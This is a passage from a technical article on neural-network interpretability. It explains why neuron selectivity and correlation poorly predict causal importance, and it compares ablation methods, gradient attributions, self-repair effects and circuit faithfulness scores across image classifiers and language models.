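μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. If these are 3 and 1, the index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. An index of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to every class, and an index of 1 means that it responds to only one. The classes are the images' true labels, so strictly speaking the index concerns firing. In an accurate classifier the labels and the outputs mostly agree.

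The index has some quirks:

- It ignores the size of the activations. Averages of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5. In small image classifiers, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports that the neurons most selective for a class are not necessarily the most active on it.
- It undervalues neurons that separate groups of classes. With ten classes, a neuron that outputs 1 on five of them and 0 on the other five divides them perfectly, but its index is only 0.38.
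- It breaks down when activations can be negative. A gated neuron with averages of 1 and −0.5 would get an index of 3, on a scale that is supposed to stop at 1.

### A network in which both measures fail

The exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons are enough to compute it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with h1 set to zero |
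|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Over the four inputs, h1 averages 1 and y averages 0.5. The products of their deviations from these averages are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which add up to zero, so the correlation between h1 and the output is 0. The selectivity index is also 0, because h1 averages 1 whether the answer is 1 or 0. Yet the network never outputs 1 when h1 is set to zero.

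Suppose we add a neuron h3 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2) with outgoing weights of zero. It equals y on every input. Its correlation with the output and its selectivity are both 1, but removing it changes nothing. Anyone who used either measure to decide which neurons to keep would keep h3 and discard one that the network needs.

Correlation misses h1 partly because it only measures straight-line relationships, and y rises and then falls as h1 goes from 0 to 2. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, doesn't have this limitation. It is as high as possible for h1, because here h1 alone determines y, but it is equally high for h3. No statistic based only on recorded activations and outputs can distinguish h3 from a neuron with identical activations that does affect the output.

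### Selectivity and damage in image classifiers

The example is contrived, so we also need evidence from trained networks. Morcos and colleagues set each neuron to zero in turn and compared the resulting rise in test loss with the neuron's selectivity, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. In a small network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

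The −0.428 correlation between selectivity and damage is less striking than it looks. Most of it came from the early layers, and Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in the later layers, where neurons are easier to interpret. Selectivity also rises with depth, while removing early neurons does more damage, so pooling all the layers would push the correlation down even if selectivity had no bearing on damage within any one layer. Still, these results don't support the natural assumption that selective neurons matter more. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying selective neurons, or synthesising the inputs that most activate them, might be misleading.

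Zhou and colleagues replied by measuring accuracy on individual classes. Their version of AlexNet sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, and one of its neurons responds to beds. Removing that neuron lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

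Both findings hold because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. The losses on "youth hostel" and "bedroom" add up to 38 points, which is about 0.1 points when averaged over all 365 classes. These two badly damaged classes therefore account for about half of an overall drop that looks negligible. The average also favours unselective neurons. Suppose removing one neuron lowers accuracy on a single class by 36.5 points, and removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points. The overall drops are 0.1 and 0.5 points, so the second neuron appears five times as important, even though the loss on any one class is too small to notice.

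Across all the neurons they tested, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed. Selectivity predicted the drop in the worst-affected class much better. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing random directions from the same layer caused smaller drops in their worst-affected classes, so the neurons' large drops are not only a result of picking the largest of 365.

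Selectivity also partly predicts which class will be worst affected. A classifier that used each neuron's selectivity for every class identified that class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing.

The training method affects how much a single neuron matters. Batch normalisation and dropout, two common techniques, reduced the damage that removing one neuron did to individual classes. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so it makes sense that it spreads class information across more neurons. A result from one network may therefore not hold for another that has the same layers but was trained differently.

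### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a neuron from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place, because the rest of it learned to work with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

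Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective. Discouraging selectivity had these effects:

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
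| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | down about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | down about 20-fold | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | down 5-fold | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | down 10-fold | down about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the weakest setting lowered it measurably, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

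Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons, where the penalty wouldn't detect it. They searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so some selectivity may have survived in combinations close to the output.

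Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance and can impair it. They limited this conclusion to convolutional networks that classify images, and it applies to selectivity for classes, not for features. A neuron that responds only to one texture can have a class selectivity near zero if that texture appears in most classes.

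The experiment has another limit, which matters more when explaining an existing network. It shows that training can produce an accurate network with few selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. AlexNet could perhaps have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed neuron, but it did learn one, and removing that neuron made the network worse at recognising bedrooms.

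In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) proposed a better test of selective neurons. If such neurons matter, removing those that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. They proposed then comparing this drop with the drop from removing a direction that represents curves across many neurons. Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class measurements come close to the first half of this test.

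### Measurements on language models

These classifiers all date from before 2021 and choose between at most a thousand answers. Language models choose between many thousands of tokens, and most current ones have gated neurons, for which the selectivity index doesn't work. In language models, researchers usually choose a group of neurons by comparing kinds of text, remove the whole group, and check whether the expected ability declines.

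Disabling neurons linked to a feature of the output often changes that feature. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that it had linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the model's MLP neurons. The predicted next word then changed part of speech 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the study disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

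In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each phenomenon, they chose the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons) whose activations differed most in size between the two sentences. They set these units to zero and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units.

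The average covers a wide range, from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also chose units separately on two halves of the sentences, and the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. But removing the units did not hurt performance significantly more on the phenomena whose units were most consistent. So even a highly reliable response may not show how much damage removing the unit will do.

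*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to an earlier study that selected units in a similar way. Language models contain a few outlier neurons, and setting them to zero severely damages performance on every task. A selection that happens to include them will seem specifically important for language when it is important for everything. This objection applies less to Kryvosheieva and colleagues. When they repeated the selection with scrambled labels, the two halves shared only about 1% of their units, and the overlap would have been much higher if outliers were being selected. Replacing the targeted units' activations with averages instead of zero also still did more damage than doing the same to random units.

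The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. It scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Removing the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the top English neurons had no significant selective effect in 12 of them, and the pattern changed when importance was scored differently. With only 44 test sentences per language, some of those 12 models may have had an effect too small to detect. The value used to replace a neuron's activation can also hide an effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that separate languages clearly but average close to zero on English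 text, so setting them to zero there does almost nothing.

The evidence is weaker for single units than for groups. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, had five models copy a web address or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They ranked individual dimensions of the attention heads' outputs in two ways:

- **By information gain:** how much does knowing a unit's activation, sorted into eight bands, reduce uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information?
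- **By ablation:** how far does the log-probability of the right answer fall with the unit set to zero?

The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models. In three others, the top units were different dimensions of the same attention head, and in the remaining model they were in different heads. Comparing only the top unit is a harsh test, because two nearly tied units can easily swap places, but the top unit is the one researchers tend to report.

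*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared selectivity with damage more directly, using ten SAE features in GPT-2 small. Each feature fired when a particular name was the correct completion of a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activation when its name was the correct answer by its average when that name was the wrong choice. The correlation between this ratio and the ablation damage was −0.56. Ablating the "Sid" feature, which had a ratio of 321.5, caused 0.34 logits of damage, while ablating the "Jane" feature, which had a ratio of 18.8, caused 1.16.

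With ten features, a correlation of −0.56 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the average on the wrong name. A feature that averages 30 on the right name has a ratio of 10 if it averages 3 on the wrong one, and a ratio of 300 if it averages 0.1. An extreme ratio mainly reflects a wrong-name average near zero, and there is little reason to expect that to predict damage.

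Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) correlated neurons in one model with neurons in another over the same text, and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, larger models had more of these shared neurons, but they made up a smaller fraction of the total. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. A single correlation computed across all of a model's neurons therefore mixes two populations, in proportions that depend on the model's size.

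### Why correlation and effect come apart

**Shared causes.** Two neurons can rise and fall together because the same part of the input drives both. This happened with the two snow neurons at the start, though only one of them affected the "ski resort" score. Neurons are harder to tell apart when the categories they respond to are related. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used activations to select neurons for particular programming languages. For some languages, removing the selected neurons did not hurt the model's performance on that language more than on the others. Neurons specific to C# and Java, which closely resemble several other languages, were harder to isolate. A neuron can also reflect a decision made elsewhere, as h3 does. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) suggests this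 may happen in the last layers of a vision transformer, where the MLP neurons represent the classes more clearly but may have less influence on the answer.

**Outgoing weights.** A neuron whose activation varies ten times as much as another's has less effect if its outgoing weights are a hundred times smaller. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) tried to identify which earlier components a neuron depends on. Ranking the components by how much their activations varied worked much worse than using a score that also included the weights. In three sizes of GPT-2, the weights alone worked almost as well as the combined score.

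A neuron's activation can correlate positively with an answer's score even when the neuron lowers that score. Suppose other neurons raise a logit by 5 whenever there is snow, and one more neuron fires on snow and lowers it by 1. The logit still rises by 4, so it correlates positively with the last neuron's activation. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) may have found something similar. Removing neurons selective for the doer of an action made its two smallest models worse at identifying that role, by 2.9% and 1.9%, but improved two larger ones by 1.9% and 14.4%. The study trained the models further after removing the neurons, so the improvement could also have come from how they adapted.

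**Redundancy.** If two neurons each add 3 to a score and the answer requires a score of at least 2, removing either neuron changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. When Munigety removed 15 name features at once, GPT-2 small still got 98.4% of the prompts right. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) found that switching off one neuron in Qwen3-1.7B changed the loss so little that noise could easily hide the effect. The paper therefore ranked the neurons by estimated impact and switched them off in groups. Across groups, the correlation between estimated impact and the change in loss was 0.71, but averaging within a group removes much of the scatter between individual neurons.

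Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed that redundancy explains Morcos and colleagues' results. They synthesised an image for each neuron and counted how many other neurons in its layer were more active on that image than the neuron itself. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, selective neurons had many of these possible substitutes, while unselective neurons had few. This fits the negative correlation in early layers, but Chen and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a network trained on ImageNet. A larger activation is also weak evidence that one neuron could replace another, because neurons differ in their usual range of activation and in their outgoing weights.

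**Interaction.** In the exclusive-or network, h1 raises the output when h2 is zero. Its correlation with y is 1 across the three inputs where h2 is zero, but 0 across all four. Munigety found that a feature's effect can change while its firing stays much the same. When the prompts were reworded, the name features fired almost as strongly as before, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

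To measure interactions fully, a researcher has to remove neurons in combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for every subset of some small groups, including a group of nine neurons involved in adding the plural "-s". Nine neurons have 512 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

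**Averaging over classes.** The bed neuron's effect almost disappears when averaged over 365 scenes, and the same happens with text. Across all prompts, removing Munigety's most selective feature lowered the right name's average lead over the wrong one by only 0.11 logits. Removing a single feature lowered that lead by about 0.67 logits on average on prompts whose answer was the feature's own name.

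## Testing whether a neuron causes the output

If researchers change a neuron's activation and keep the input the same, any change in the output comes from that intervention, not from something else that affects both the neuron and the output. But the result depends on the new value they choose, and the rest of the network can respond in ways that make the neuron look more or less important than it is.

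### Erasing trees from pictures of churches

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this test on a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. They first looked for neurons whose activation maps overlapped with the trees in the finished pictures. These neurons fire before the picture exists, so they can't have been detecting trees in it, but they might have been active when trees appeared without helping to produce them.

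Bau and colleagues therefore took the 20 of the layer's 512 neurons that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and where a tree vanished, the network drew the walls and windows behind it. So the group helps to draw trees. The test doesn't show what each of the 20 neurons contributes, and the surviving trees suggest that other neurons can draw them too.

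The same researchers tested how well a classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Setting the four most important neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and zeroing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 neurons and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. They ranked the neurons on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so the drop didn't come from picking neurons that happened to matter on the test images.

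### Choosing the replacement value

These experiments used zero ablation, as did Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues in their work on selectivity. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is silent on most inputs, but other neurons may never output it. There is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and researchers have several alternatives:

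- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0. It shows what happens when the neuron adds nothing.
- **Mean ablation** uses the neuron's average over a set of inputs. It shows whether the output depends on how this input differs from the average.
- **Resampled ablation** copies the activation from a random input. It shows what happens when the neuron carries realistic but irrelevant information, usually averaged over many draws.
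- **Swapping** copies the activation from a chosen input that differs in one respect, such as "France" instead of "Canada". It shows whether the neuron carries that difference to the output.
- **Scaling** multiplies the activation by a number such as 0.5 or 2. It shows whether the output changes steadily with the activation or only past some threshold.

Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a picture of a ski resort and 2 on a picture of a glacier, and the two kinds of picture are equally common. The score for "ski resort" exceeds the score for "glacier" by 2 × activation − 5. For the ski resort picture, the interventions give:

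| Intervention | Activation | Lead of "ski resort" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | ski resort |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | glacier |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | ski resort |
| Resampled | 4 or 2 | 3 or −1 | either |
| Swapped with the glacier picture | 2 | −1 | glacier |
| Doubled | 8 | 11 | ski resort |

A researcher who counts changed answers would conclude from zero ablation that the network needs this neuron and from mean ablation that it doesn't. The conclusions are reversed for the glacier picture, where zero ablation leaves the answer at "glacier" but mean ablation raises the lead from −1 to 1 and changes the answer to "ski resort".

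Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. For a pair of inputs on which the neuron outputs a and a′, replacing a with the value v gives

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the average of a and a′. The original activation has a dose of 1 and the other input's activation has a dose of −1. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 and zero ablation has a dose of −3, so zero ablation moves the neuron twice as far as a full swap does. Mean ablation isn't always mild either. For another pair with activations of 4 and 3.8, the same replacement value of 3 would be a dose of −9, because the two activations are so close together.

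In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain the differences by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation removes its information about the input, but the new value can also give later layers false information. They propose replacing the activation with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. This constant carries no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from false information.

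They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median attention head or MLP block, substituting the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the values they substituted. The percentages may be different for single neurons, since the test used whole heads and MLP blocks. Finding the best constant also requires a search for each component, which zero ablation doesn't need.

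Zero ablation can also exaggerate how well a set of components preserves the model's prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only a small set of components and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was resampled. Zeroing everything outside the set also removes the components that opposed the prediction, so the correct token's score can be higher than in the intact model.

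### Encoded or used

A network encodes a piece of information if someone can read it from the activations, and uses it if the information affects the output. The neuron h3 in the exclusive-or example encodes the answer perfectly, but the network doesn't use h3.

Huang and colleagues, whose audit found many errors in OpenAI's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, also tested whether the model uses the concepts in those descriptions. Their example prompt is "The year after 2023 is". Suppose a description says that a neuron represents years. The researcher records the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then runs the model on the 2023 prompt with that activation swapped in. If the model gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't determine the year the model uses, even if it fires on every year.

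The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the other prompt's answer. The model must already get the task right. Otherwise, a swap could fail because the model can't do the task, even if the neuron does affect the output.

The year prompts were an illustration. The experiment covered six concepts, with two tasks per concept and 256 pairs of prompts per task. For example, one task for numbers was converting miles to kilometres, and one for locations was naming a country's capital. Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they swapped groups ranging from 1% of the neurons to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways: by the descriptions and their scores, by how much more the neurons fired on the concept's tokens than on other tokens, and at random.

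On most tasks, the groups chosen by description did no better than random ones. The exception was numbers, where they beat random groups but did much worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept produced 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still about 1,280 neurons. Neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when several consecutive layers were swapped together. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer as predicted on any task.

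These results are stronger evidence against the descriptions than against reading activations, because groups of neurons chosen by activation did much better than chance. The test is also strict for single neurons, because one that raises the score for 2001 without making it the top answer fails, just like one that does nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues have since found single neurons with large effects. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. They identified a few neurons whose activations most sharply separated true statements from false ones, then swapped those activations between the two statements in each pair.

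In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping one neuron reduced the right answer's lead, summed across the two statements, by 52.7%, from 7.78 logits to 3.67. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, two neurons accounted for 53.9 to 56.6% of the lead. The right answer was still ahead on average, so these neurons would probably fail Huang and colleagues' test on many pairs. A true-or-false judgment may also be easier to concentrate in one neuron than a year or a capital city.

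The same study shows that output weights alone can't establish whether a neuron causes the output. Many other neurons and directions had output vectors that clearly promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity, but some of them had no measurable effect on the verdict, and others worked against it.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 458,752 runs of the model for each input. Gradients are much cheaper. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all the neurons, and the simplest estimate of a neuron's contribution is

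activation × gradient = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the activation and y is the output. This estimates how far y would fall if h were zero. For another replacement value h′, the first factor becomes h − h′.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from h to the replacement, so it can be too high or too low. If y = ReLU(h − 3) and h = 4, the slope is 1 and the estimated drop in y is 4, but setting h to zero lowers y only from 1 to 0. If y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), y rises until h reaches 1 and then levels off. At h = 2 the slope is 0, so the estimated drop is 0, but setting h to zero lowers y from 1 to 0.

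Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope along a path from the replacement to the real activation:

contribution = (h − h′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h dα

Here all the neurons in the layer move together from their replacement values to their real ones as α goes from 0 to 1. In both examples the contribution is 1, the correct value. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output, as long as no connections skip the layer. In practice, researchers average the slope at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, the first example gives 1.2 instead of 1.

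Integrated gradients can still differ from ablation results when neurons interact. Let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), with both neurons at 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients assign each neuron 0.5, which shares the credit fairly but poorly predicts the effect of removing one neuron. Activation times gradient assigns each neuron 0. These scores match the effect of removing one neuron but don't reflect the effect of removing both. Integrated gradients also depend on the starting values, and the path can pass through combinations of activations that no real input produces.

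### Active neurons that lower the output

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses integrated gradients to compute how much each channel across ResNet-50 raises or lowers the score of the network's top answer. Its method is called contribution decomposition, or CODEC. Processing 50,000 images with ten points per path took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

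A ReLU activation is never negative, but its contribution to a score can be, because later weights may make the score fall as the activation rises. If a channel's activation is 5 and the score's average slope between activations of 0 and 5 is −0.4, the channel contributes −2. A neuron that detects stripes might raise the score for "zebra" and lower the score for "horse" on the same picture.

Contributions showed patterns that activations alone do not. At every layer, contributions were sparser than activations, meaning that a smaller share of the channels accounted for most of the total, and they became sparser with depth. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score from some parts of an image tended to lower it strongly from others. This link weakened in later layers, where a channel was more likely to either mainly raise or mainly lower the score.

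The researchers then tested whether contributions identify the channels that control a class better than activations do. CODEC trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that tend to act together. For comparison, the researchers trained another on the activations. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the group most correlated with that class, then either removed the group's top channels or kept only those.

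Groups found from contributions needed fewer channels to eliminate a class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. When the researchers kept only the selected channels, the network could classify the spiders accurately but little else. Removing channels was much more effective from the seventh block of layers onwards.

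The contributions had an advantage in this comparison because their calculation includes the network's top answer, while the activations' doesn't. Comparing them with channels chosen directly for their selectivity to each class would have been a tougher test. But the researchers found a more striking problem with activations in the deeper half of a vision transformer. Removing the residual-stream coordinates that activations linked to a class harmed other classes more than that one. Some of the coordinates most active for a class may have made the model less likely to predict it.

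### Internal states that never occur naturally

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Swapping can too, even though it uses a real activation. If two neurons are always both 1 or both 0, swapping only the first can produce 1 and 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough single-neuron swaps will produce unnatural combinations in almost any network. The exception is a network whose natural activations already include every combination of values within the neurons' ranges.

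An intervention that puts a network in an unnatural state can make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that adds the outputs of three ReLU neurons to get a score, with a positive score meaning class A. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first neuron or the second, and those from class B activate none. Suppose a researcher calculates the average difference between the two classes' activations in the layer below and adds it to that layer's activations for a class B input. The score rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, as expected. But all of that score comes from the third neuron, which never fires on a natural input from either class.

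Whether this matters depends on the claim. The experiment shows that changing the layer in this way can change the answer, but not how the network normally recognises class A. If the unnatural part of a change has no effect on later layers, it also doesn't undermine claims about the output. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range and checking whether it activates neurons that are normally inactive. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations. In a language model, this reduced the distance without making the intervention less accurate, though they acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden route.

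When scaling a single neuron's activation, it helps to stay within the values the neuron naturally takes. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the effects changed almost linearly between the original activation and the swapped one, but levelled off beyond that.

### When other neurons compensate

Ablating a component may hardly change the output, even if the component contributed a lot to it, because later components can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer led another to increase its effect.

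Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families on ordinary text.

Part of the compensation comes from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. By one rough estimate, this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of the compensation.

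Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is the head's total effect, while its direct effect is 1, so a researcher has to say which of the two they mean.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating neurons aren't switching on in response to damage. They were opposing the signal all along, and their contribution changes steadily as the signal weakens:

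contribution = own + γ × dose

The first term doesn't depend on the signal. If it is 1 and γ is −2, the neuron contributes −1 in the intact model, where the dose is 1. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 3 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the values before and after an ablation might think that the neuron had compensated for the ablation.

Of the 81 downstream neurons and directions they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the units' contributions at two other doses, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it comes from one task, and they chose the units for their links to words about truth. In ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varied greatly from token to token. For one head, no neuron was among the top ten compensators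 on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. One steady mechanism may therefore explain compensation in the true-or-false task but not all of the compensation in ordinary text.

Compensation is less of a problem if the aim is only to find the important components. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when the model makes up for part of the loss. When compensation is nearly complete, they no longer stand out, and the remedy is to remove components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backup attention heads by measuring each candidate again after removing the main heads. Its ranking stayed stable whether the removed activations were replaced with zero, the mean, a resampled value or random noise.

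### Effects that hold only in some contexts

The network that generates pictures of churches also has neurons for doors. Bau and colleagues set 20 of them to high activations at different places in 10,000 pictures. On a building, this often added a door of a suitable size and style, especially where there had been a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations almost never produced a door.

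We might conclude that these neurons are enough to draw a door if we tested them only on buildings, or that they do nothing if we tested them only on the sky. The average effect over all positions would be small and would not describe either case well.

Changing the context can also reveal a side effect that the original test missed. Grant and colleagues extend their small network with a third class, C, whose score depends partly on a value from the context. On natural inputs, the network can output C only if that value exceeds 1. Activating the normally silent neuron lowers this threshold to 0.75. With this intervention, the network gives the intended answer, A, at a context value of 0.5, but gives C at 0.9.

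Nobody can test every context, so a causal claim should include the range of inputs it was tested on. For the door neurons, a defensible claim is that they add doors in places where a door fits the rest of the picture. This is more informative than a single average effect because it shows that the surroundings also affect whether the network draws a door.

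## Explaining one output with a set of neurons

Most answers depend on many neurons. To explain such an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that should account for one behaviour. To build circuits from MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues score each neuron by how much it contributes to the output, keep the highest-scoring ones, replace the activations of all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

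### Faithfulness and completeness

Their main test is subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should continue with "are" rather than "is". In harder sentences, such as those starting "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The measure of behaviour, m, is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

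Two scores show how well a circuit accounts for this lead:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(all) is the average lead in the intact model, and m(none) is the average lead when every neuron's activation is replaced by its mean over a dataset. For m(circuit), only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations. For m(rest), all the other neurons keep theirs and the circuit's are replaced. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, since a lower score is better.)

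Two circuits with invented leads show why both scores are necessary:

| Neurons with real activations | Lead, circuit A | Lead, circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| All except the circuit | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Both circuits have a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9, but their completeness is (1.8 − 1) / 4 = 0.2 for circuit A and (4.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.8 for circuit B. Circuit B can produce most of the lead, but the rest of the model can too, and faithfulness alone doesn't reveal this backup.

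The scores are ratios of averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel. If the correct verb normally leads by 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit alone gives leads of 7 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is still 1 (taking m(none) as 0). Faithfulness can also rise above 1 if the omitted neurons were lowering the correct verb's lead.

Attention blocks also keep running, because only MLP neurons count as units here. A faithful circuit therefore shows which MLP neurons the task requires, but not that those neurons could perform it alone.

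### Where to read the neurons

Arora and colleagues chose each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They first scored neurons with integrated gradients, taking each neuron's replacement value from the other sentence in the pair. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

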